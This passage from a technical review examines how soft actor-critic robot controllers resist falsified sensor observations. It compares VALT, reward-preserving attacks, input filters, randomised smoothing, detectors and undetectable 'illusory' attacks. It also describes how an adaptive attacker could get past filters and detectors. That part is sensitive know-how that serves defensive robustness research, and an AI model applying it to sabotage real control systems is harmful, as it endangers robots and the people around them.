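VALT-SOFT needed the penalty on Ant, where it scored 74 alone and 2,757 with the penalty added. Robust-SAC, which has only the penalty, scored 68. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that an agent needs some smoothness before it can learn to counter an adversary, and that this smoothness also helps the adversary learn.

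On Walker2d, however, the same penalty cut VALT-EPS's worst score by more than 3,000 points. Each score comes from one agent, so the drop may be due to the method or to an unlucky training run. Someone training a new robot would not know in advance whether to add the penalty. Robust-SAC also benefited from tuning, because Nakanishi and colleagues tried six penalty weights.

An evaluation can miss a weakness by leaving out a single attack. On Hopper, VALT-SOFT without the penalty scored at least 3,219 under seven attacks but 650 under the eighth, a PPO-trained SA-RL adversary. Without that attack, it would have looked like the most robust agent on the task.

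The minQ attack is unusually effective against VALT agents because their critics estimate returns under continued attack, so an attacker who obtains the critic can use it to estimate long-term damage. On Ant, minQ reduced VALT-SOFT's return to 2,757, while the four learned adversaries left it between 3,684 and 5,152. An optimal adversary would do at least as much damage as minQ, so the learned adversaries were evidently far from optimal.

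Nakanishi and colleagues attribute VALT's advantage over SAC-PPO partly to the softer adversary, which changes the target from a Nash equilibrium to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. This explanation fits VALT-SOFT better than VALT-EPS. By the last part of training, VALT-EPS always uses the observation from its gradient search, yet it beat SAC-PPO on all four tasks. Avoiding an adversary that lags behind the agent may matter as much as softness.

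### Choosing the strength of the attack in each state

VALT keeps the maximum perturbation size the same throughout the task. Schott and colleagues argue that an adversary should instead adjust it to the situation. A robot crossing open ground can recover from a large error, but the same error on a narrow bridge may make the crossing impossible. If the agent has to cross that bridge, training against the full attack teaches it only that crossing fails.

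Their reward-preserving attacks leave the agent a fixed share ρ of what it stands to lose:

Q_attack(s,a) ≥ Q_worst(s,a) + ρ [ Q_clean(s,a) − Q_worst(s,a) ]

Q_clean is the best achievable return without an attack, Q_worst is the best under the strongest attack, and Q_attack is the best under the chosen attack. At ρ = 1 the agent must still be able to earn Q_clean, and at ρ = 0 the adversary may use its full strength.

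These optimal values are unknown for a walking robot, so Schott and colleagues estimate them for a reference policy, a copy of the agent that changes more slowly. One network estimates the reference policy's return under a constant attack strength, including zero and full strength. Another estimates the policy's return if the adversary uses a given strength now and reward-preserving attacks afterwards. At each step, the algorithm tries 40 strengths, each three quarters of the one before, and finds the largest that satisfies the condition.

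Suppose the clean value in a state is 100, the value under the strongest attack is 20 and ρ is 0.6. The agent's expected return under attack must then be at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. If the estimated returns at strengths of 0.3, 0.225 and 0.169 are 20, 45 and 70, the algorithm selects 0.169 because only that strength meets the minimum. On the bridge, it might have to select a much lower strength.

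The algorithm treats this value as a soft limit and draws the actual strength from an exponential distribution that falls below the limit 99 percent of the time. The average strength is therefore less than a quarter of the limit, about 0.037 in the example. The occasional stronger attacks help the networks learn about the whole range of strengths. FGM_QAC, the single-step attack on SAC's critic, sets the direction of each perturbation.

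Schott and colleagues trained a SAC agent on HalfCheetah-v5 for 20 million steps without attacks, then fine-tuned it for 30 million steps against this adversary. They ran three seeds per setting and compared the results with those from fine-tuning at a fixed attack strength and at a strength drawn uniformly from a range.

Agents trained at a fixed attack strength did well near that strength but worse at much smaller or larger ones. Sampling the strength uniformly during training made agents robust over a wider range. The reward-preserving agent with ρ = 0.6 scored higher than the uniformly trained agents at every tested strength and without an attack. Values of ρ between 0.3 and 0.7 all worked well. Results were similar with two other ways of choosing the attack direction, although agents tuned to one strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength.

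This is good evidence that varying the strength by state helps against simple attacks on this task. It is much weaker evidence of general robustness, because all three test attacks were either random or took a single gradient step. Schott and colleagues did not test the agents against SA-RL, PA-AD or a multi-step minQ attack. Their largest test strength, an L2 length of 0.2, is a third of the largest change the 2025 benchmark allows on HalfCheetah, if both groups scale observations the same way. Fine-tuning took 30 times as many steps as VALT's entire training on the older version of the task, so the method has not yet shown VALT's main advantage.

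### When does an agent become too cautious?

Giving up some clean return to withstand attacks may be a sensible trade. An agent is too cautious if it gives up more than the expected attacks justify, or if it gives up return without becoming more robust.

On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS earned a return of 6,027 without an attack, compared with 10,985 for undefended SAC. If every episode is either clean or under the strongest attack, VALT-EPS earns more on average than undefended SAC only when at least 51 percent of episodes are attacked. For Robust-SAC, the threshold is at least 69 percent. Either defence would therefore lower the average return on this task for a robot that is rarely attacked. On Ant, however, VALT-SOFT earned a slightly higher clean return than the undefended agent. Under random noise, it earned 6,552, compared with 996 for the undefended agent.

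An agent can also become too cautious when it plans for an attack that makes the task impossible. Suppose an agent can cross a bridge for 100 points or stay at home for 10, and the strongest attack always makes it fall off the bridge and earn nothing. An agent trained for the worst case will stay at home. With a reward-preserving attack at ρ = 0.6, crossing is still worth 60, so the agent learns to cross.

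Schott and colleagues show the same effect in a small grid world, although their adversary altered the agent's movements rather than its observations. The agent avoided the path to the goal when it used a standard worst-case method, but reached the goal with their version of the method at ρ = 0.3.

An agent can still choose a safer route under reward preservation. Suppose a narrow bridge is worth 100 without an attack and 0 under the strongest one, while a wide bridge is worth 90 in both cases. At ρ = 0.6, the narrow bridge is worth 60, so the agent takes the wide one. But if the strongest attack also makes the wide bridge impassable, the wide bridge's value falls to 54 and the agent takes the narrow one. Setting the maximum attack strength too high can therefore remove the agent's reason to prefer a safer route, even when the actual attacks are moderate.

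### From simulation to physical robots

Nakanishi et al. and Schott et al. tested their defended SAC agents only in simulation. Haarnoja et al. ran a SAC-trained policy on a physical Minitaur robot but did not falsify its observations. Fan et al. attacked a physical wheeled robot, but its controller was based on PPO.

Adversarial training on a physical robot would be slow and risky. At 50 control steps per second, the 5 million extra steps that SAC-PPO needs would take 28 hours, during which the adversary would alter the robot's observations to make it fall. VALT avoids those extra steps, but the robot would usually still act on false observations for half of its training. A designer could train the agent in simulation and transfer only the finished controller, but the controller's robustness would then also depend on how well the simulator reproduces the real robot's falls and recoveries.

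## Can a filter or detector protect an agent that is already trained?

A filter or detector changes the sensors' observation before it reaches the actor network. An engineer can add one to a trained SAC controller without retraining it. Results on SAC so far are mostly discouraging. In a 2026 benchmark, the best filter recovered about 40 percent of the return that a simulated lander lost to a gradient attack, and several other defences did far more damage than the attacks.

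### What each defence does to an observation

The RoAd-RL benchmark by Mohan and colleagues includes seven defences of this kind.

| Defence | What it does to the observation | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | rescales each coordinate using the environment's bounds and cuts off values outside −1 to 1 | environment's bounds |
| Moving average | replaces each coordinate with the mean of its latest readings | 3 readings |
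| Median smoothing | replaces each coordinate with the median of its latest readings | 5 readings |
| Gaussian noise | adds an independent random number to each coordinate | standard deviation 0.01 |
| Quantisation | rounds each coordinate to one of 16 levels | 4 bits |
| Outlier clipping | pulls back values that lie unusually far from the median | 4 median absolute deviations |
| Detector | replaces a suspicious observation with the last one it judged clean | statistics of recent observations |

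Clipping stops only values that are impossible in the environment. If an attacker changes a reading from 0.35 to 0.39 and both values are within the bounds, the false reading passes unchanged.

Quantisation can remove that perturbation. With sixteen evenly spaced levels between −1 and 1, the levels are 0.133 apart, and both 0.35 and 0.39 round to 0.333. But if the true reading is 0.38 and the attacker reports 0.42, the two round to 0.333 and 0.467, so the filter increases the error from 0.04 to 0.133.

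A moving average works well against perturbations that change sign, but it also delays real changes in what the agent observes. Suppose a walker's true tilt is 0 until a shove at step 5 raises it to 0.30, and an attacker shifts the observed tilt by +0.06 and −0.06 on alternate steps.

| Step | True tilt | Reading under attack | Three-step average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.02 | +0.02 |
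| 4 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.32 | +0.02 |

While the tilt is steady, the average removes two thirds of the perturbation, and it would remove all of a perturbation that cycled through +0.06, 0 and −0.06. But just after the shove, the average understates the tilt by 0.18, three times the error the attacker could cause without the filter. A median of five readings would completely remove the effect of a single false reading, but even without an attack it would give a tilt of 0 for two steps after the shove.

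### How the defences performed on SAC

Mohan and colleagues trained SAC, PPO and DQN agents on LunarLander and highway-v0. They combined these six agents with four attack settings (FGSM, PGD, JSMA and no attack) and eight defence settings (the seven defences and none), which gives 192 configurations. They ran each configuration at budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, with three random seeds per budget and 40 episodes per seed. The seeds vary only the episodes, so each algorithm has only one trained agent per task.

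The table gives SAC's scores, where 1 again means no loss of return. Mohan and colleagues published no scores for clipping.

| Task and attack | No defence | Moving average | Median | Gaussian noise | Quantisation | Outlier clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, FGSM | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.968 | 0.827 | 0.387 | −0.862 | −0.633 |
| LunarLander, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.656 | 0.556 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
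| LunarLander, JSMA | 0.802 | 0.837 | 0.819 | 0.663 | 0.285 | −0.851 | −0.737 |
| highway-v0, FGSM | 1.002 | 0.541 | 0.530 | 1.001 | 0.987 | 0.318 | 0.153 |
| highway-v0, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.546 | 1.003 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |
| highway-v0, JSMA | 1.003 | 0.547 | 0.549 | 1.002 | 0.982 | 0.314 | 0.166 |

For the SAC lander, the moving average was the best defence under all three attacks, but its gain was large only under PGD, where it raised the score from 0.590 to 0.752 and recovered 40 percent of the loss. The gain under FGSM was 0.003, which is too small to interpret without published standard deviations.

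On highway-v0, the moving average cut SAC's score almost in half, although the attacks had done no damage. This contradicts Mohan and colleagues' conclusion that temporal smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance". The DQN agent on the same task kept at least 96 percent of its clean score with the moving average. SAC may depend more on up-to-date readings because it outputs continuous commands, while DQN picks from a short list of manoeuvres.

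The average may have beaten the median because it reacts sooner. Mohan and colleagues suggest instead that the perturbations persisted over time rather than appearing as isolated spikes. But an average cannot remove a constant perturbation, so at least part of PGD's perturbation of the lander's observations must have changed from step to step.

The PPO results are weak evidence of how well the defences work. On LunarLander, the PPO agent was so weak to begin with that several attacks and defences improved its return. On highway-v0, it scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 published combinations of attack and defence, as one would expect if its choices hardly depended on its observations.

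### Why some defences did more harm than the attacks

With outlier clipping, the SAC lander's scores under the three attacks differ by less than 0.02, while without a defence they range from 0.590 to 0.967, so the clipping itself must have caused nearly all the damage. The same is true of both the detector and outlier clipping on highway-v0.

Both defences compare each reading with the ones before it, but a descending lander keeps reaching states it has not been in recently. LunarLander's observation also includes two values that switch from 0 to 1 when a leg touches the ground. If the recent readings are all 0, their median absolute deviation is also 0, and outlier clipping may hold the value at 0 after touchdown. The detector may make its own errors worse, because the lander keeps moving after the detector substitutes an old observation, and the next true reading then looks even more unusual.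 Mohan and colleagues did not publish the detector's false alarm rate, which would test this explanation.

Quantisation harmed the lander for the simpler reason that it introduced larger errors than the attack. On a scale from −1 to 1, rounding to 16 levels can shift a single coordinate by up to 0.067, while the attacker could shift all eight coordinates together by an L2 distance of at most 0.05.

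The results with Gaussian noise also show a weakness in the FGSM attack. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of eight coordinates, so its typical L2 length is 0.028, close to the 0.025 midpoint of the range of attack budgets. FGSM alone reduced the SAC lander's return by about 3 percent, and adding the noise reduced it by another 14 points, so FGSM had probably perturbed the observations in a poor direction.

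Anyone repeating these tests should check the software version. Release 0.0.2 of Mohan and colleagues' library measures outliers in standard deviations, and its listed defences include a projection onto principal components instead of the detector.

### What an attacker who knows about the filter would do

In RoAd-RL, the attack receives the true observation and the agent's policy, but not the defence, which processes the observation afterwards. Mohan and colleagues describe no attack that accounts for a defence, so the attacks were apparently not adaptive. Their PGD attack was also fairly weak because it took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Starting from the true observation, it could reach the limit only if every step went in the same direction.

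An adaptive attacker could defeat the moving average by holding the same perturbation for three steps. Averaging three identical perturbations gives the same perturbation, so the filter would not reduce it. The filter only limits how quickly the attacker can change the error. The score of 0.752 therefore applies to an attacker who does not know about the averaging, and the lander might do much worse against one who does.

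The other defences call for different changes:

- Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it hides the gradient. The attacker can leave the rounding out when computing the gradient, or train an SA-RL adversary, which needs no gradient. The best targets are coordinates close to the boundary between two levels.
- Against added noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.
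- Against the detector, the attacker can keep each perturbation just small enough to avoid an alarm. It can also set off the alarm on purpose, which leaves the agent acting on an outdated observation.

### Training SAC with the filter in place

Some of the harm in RoAd-RL may have occurred because the agents had never trained with the filters. Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested SAC on MuJoCo tasks with three input transformations: rounding, vector quantisation and a denoising network. Vector quantisation replaces the observation with the nearest entry in a fixed set of vectors. They recommend using rounding and vector quantisation in both training and testing, so this defence isn't designed for an agent that is already trained. They report that vector quantisation worked best and resisted several existing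 attacks.

Their theory limits the loss of return to a constant times

max over s and ŝ in B(s) of ‖ T₁(s) − T₂(ŝ) ‖₂

where T₁ is the transformation during training and T₂ the one during testing. A designer can make this small in two ways. One is to map the true and the false observation to nearly the same vector, and the other is to leave training unchanged and reconstruct the true observation at test time.

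However, the limit does not explain why quantisation should help. Some true observations always lie close to a boundary between two levels, where a tiny perturbation moves the quantised value by a full step. The worst case over all states is therefore at least that step, which can exceed the attacker's budget. Any benefit must come from the many states that are not near a boundary. The proof also assumes the policy's spread is constant, whereas a SAC actor's spread depends on the observation.

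### What randomised smoothing can certify

Of the seven defences, only added noise has a mathematical guarantee. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. The adversary has a budget B that limits the combined L2 norm of its perturbations over the whole episode. It can adapt to everything that has happened so far and use the budget at any time.

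Suppose the noisy agent succeeds with probability p when there is no attack. Then its probability of success under any such attack is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An agent that lands safely in 95 percent of episodes would still land safely in at least 74 percent if B equals σ, and in at least 36 percent if B is twice σ. The proof shows that, in the worst possible environment, an adaptive adversary can do no better than to spend its whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation. The problem then reduces to shifting a single bell curve by B.

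Kumar and colleagues extend this to average returns. They run the noisy agent for 10,000 episodes, estimate the distribution of its returns, and use the formula to calculate how far an attack could shift that distribution. The method makes no assumptions about the policy, so it applies to SAC. It also avoids the problem that stopped earlier certificates from working with continuous torques, because it certifies the return and allows individual actions to change.

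The guarantee has a serious limitation for walking robots, whose attackers usually have a fresh budget at every step. On Walker2d, an L∞ budget of 0.05 on 17 coordinates for 1,000 steps gives

B = 0.05 × √(17 × 1,000) ≈ 6.5

Lowering B/σ to 1 would require adding noise 6.5 times as large as the normal variation in each coordinate, and no controller could walk with that much noise. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that their certificates did not scale with the length of a game. The noise in RoAd-RL is far too small to certify anything useful. At σ = 0.01, a single perturbation of length 0.05 would reduce a certified success rate of 95 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

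The certificate covers only the noisy agent in the environment where the designer measured its returns, so it doesn't apply to the same actor without noise or to a physical robot that behaves differently from the simulator. It also can't improve an agent that performs poorly with noise, such as the undefended SAC agent on Ant. Kumar and colleagues therefore also added noise during training. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same trade-off, in which more noise makes the policy more robust until the noise starts to reduce the reward.

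Kumar and colleagues tested DQN on three tasks and DDPG on one, but did not test SAC. On a one-point game of Pong and on balancing a pole, the certified return of the noisy agents was higher than the return of undefended agents under an actual attack.

### Detecting an attack and repairing the observation

A detector does less harm if its false alarms have mild consequences. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) uses two neural networks with a memory of past observations. The first, the detector, learns to reconstruct normal sequences and raises an alarm when its reconstruction differs too much from the observation it received. The second, the denoiser, replaces the observation with its estimate of the true one, but only after an alarm. To train the denoiser, Xiong and colleagues recorded observations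 first and applied the attacks afterwards, so the robot never has to act under attack during training.

The defence was tested on PPO and TD3 agents, not on SAC. The table gives the lowest mean return across four attacks: MAD, minQ, SA-RL and an attack that uses a planner to choose harmful target actions. The last column shows results for a PPO agent trained with ATLA.

| Task | TD3, undefended | TD3, defended | PPO, undefended | PPO, defended | ATLA |
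|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 267 | 2,219 | 217 | 2,615 | 1,761 |
| Walker2d | 187 | 4,005 | −38 | 1,393 | 1,430 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,017 | 8,174 | 274 | 3,765 | 4,617 |
| Ant | −893 | 2,137 | −351 | 1,042 | 3,765 |
| Humanoid | 420 | 4,042 | 396 | 1,695 | 2,719 |

The defence raised every agent's worst score, and the agents kept at least 91 percent of their clean return. Xiong and colleagues describe the defence as comparable with ATLA because it scored higher in five of ten cases. However, four of those five cases were TD3 agents, and the only PPO agent among them was on Hopper.

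The attacker in these tests did not know about the defence. Xiong and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, which lowered the return by at most 28 percent and raised it in 23 of the 40 combinations of agent and attack, by as much as 63 percent. An attacker who knows the defence can always reuse the old perturbations, so a large rise means the adaptive search was poor.

The formulas in the appendix suggest one reason. To avoid an alarm, the attacker must keep the detector's reconstruction close to the false observation, but the formulas instead push it away from the true observation. If the code follows them, three of the four adaptive attacks may have made an alarm more likely. The fourth, SA-RL retrained against the defended agent, does not use these formulas and lowered the return by at most 16 percent.

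TD3 is the most similar to SAC of the algorithms tested, so its results are a reason to try the defence on SAC. The defence would need a lot of data, however. Xiong and colleagues recorded 10 to 20 million normal observations per task, several times the number of steps VALT needs to train a robust SAC agent from scratch.

### False observations that look normal

Detectors rely on the traces that attacks leave, such as the mismatch between the reported motion and the agent's actions after an ordinary attack. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) train an adversary that avoids this mismatch. It lowers the agent's return while keeping the KL divergence between normal and attacked sequences of observations and actions below a chosen threshold.

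The divergence can even be zero. Suppose a pendulum starts out leaning slightly to the left. The attacker reports that it leans equally far to the right, then shows the agent a simulation of how that imaginary pendulum would respond to each torque. The agent sees a consistent episode while the real pendulum falls. If both starting positions are equally common, no statistical test on the agent's observations and actions can detect the attack.

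Franzmeyer and colleagues attacked PPO agents and used SAC only to train the adversary. They tuned the detector to raise a false alarm in 3 percent of normal episodes. The table gives the agent's mean return and, in brackets, the share of episodes the detector flagged. SA-RL and the learned illusory attack had an L2 budget of 0.2 per step, and the perfect illusory attack had a budget of 1.

| Task | No attack | SA-RL | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
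|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |

Staying hidden made illusory attacks less damaging, but the learned version still removed all of the return on Hopper and HalfCheetah. People were no better than the software at detecting these attacks. In a small study, ten participants marked 81 percent of videos of SA-RL attacks as suspicious, but only 32 percent of videos of illusory attacks and 34 percent of videos without an attack.

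An illusory attacker needs an accurate model of how the environment responds to the agent's actions, which is much easier to build for a simulated pendulum than for a robot on rough ground. It must also control every sensor whose readings could contradict the false observations. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the sensor channels as well as improving detectors. The attack does not depend on PPO, so SAC agents are probably vulnerable too, but that remains to be tested.

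*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) did test a stealthy attack on SAC, in a simulated power system. The attacker limited a PGD attack until a standard statistical test could not distinguish the false observations from real ones. The harm to the electricity consumption score was 0.085 for SAC, 0.104 for PPO with continuous actions and 0.025 for PPO with discrete ones. The changes between successive observations still differed from normal, so a detector that checks sequences might have caught this attack, but not an attack built to keep the whole sequence plausible.
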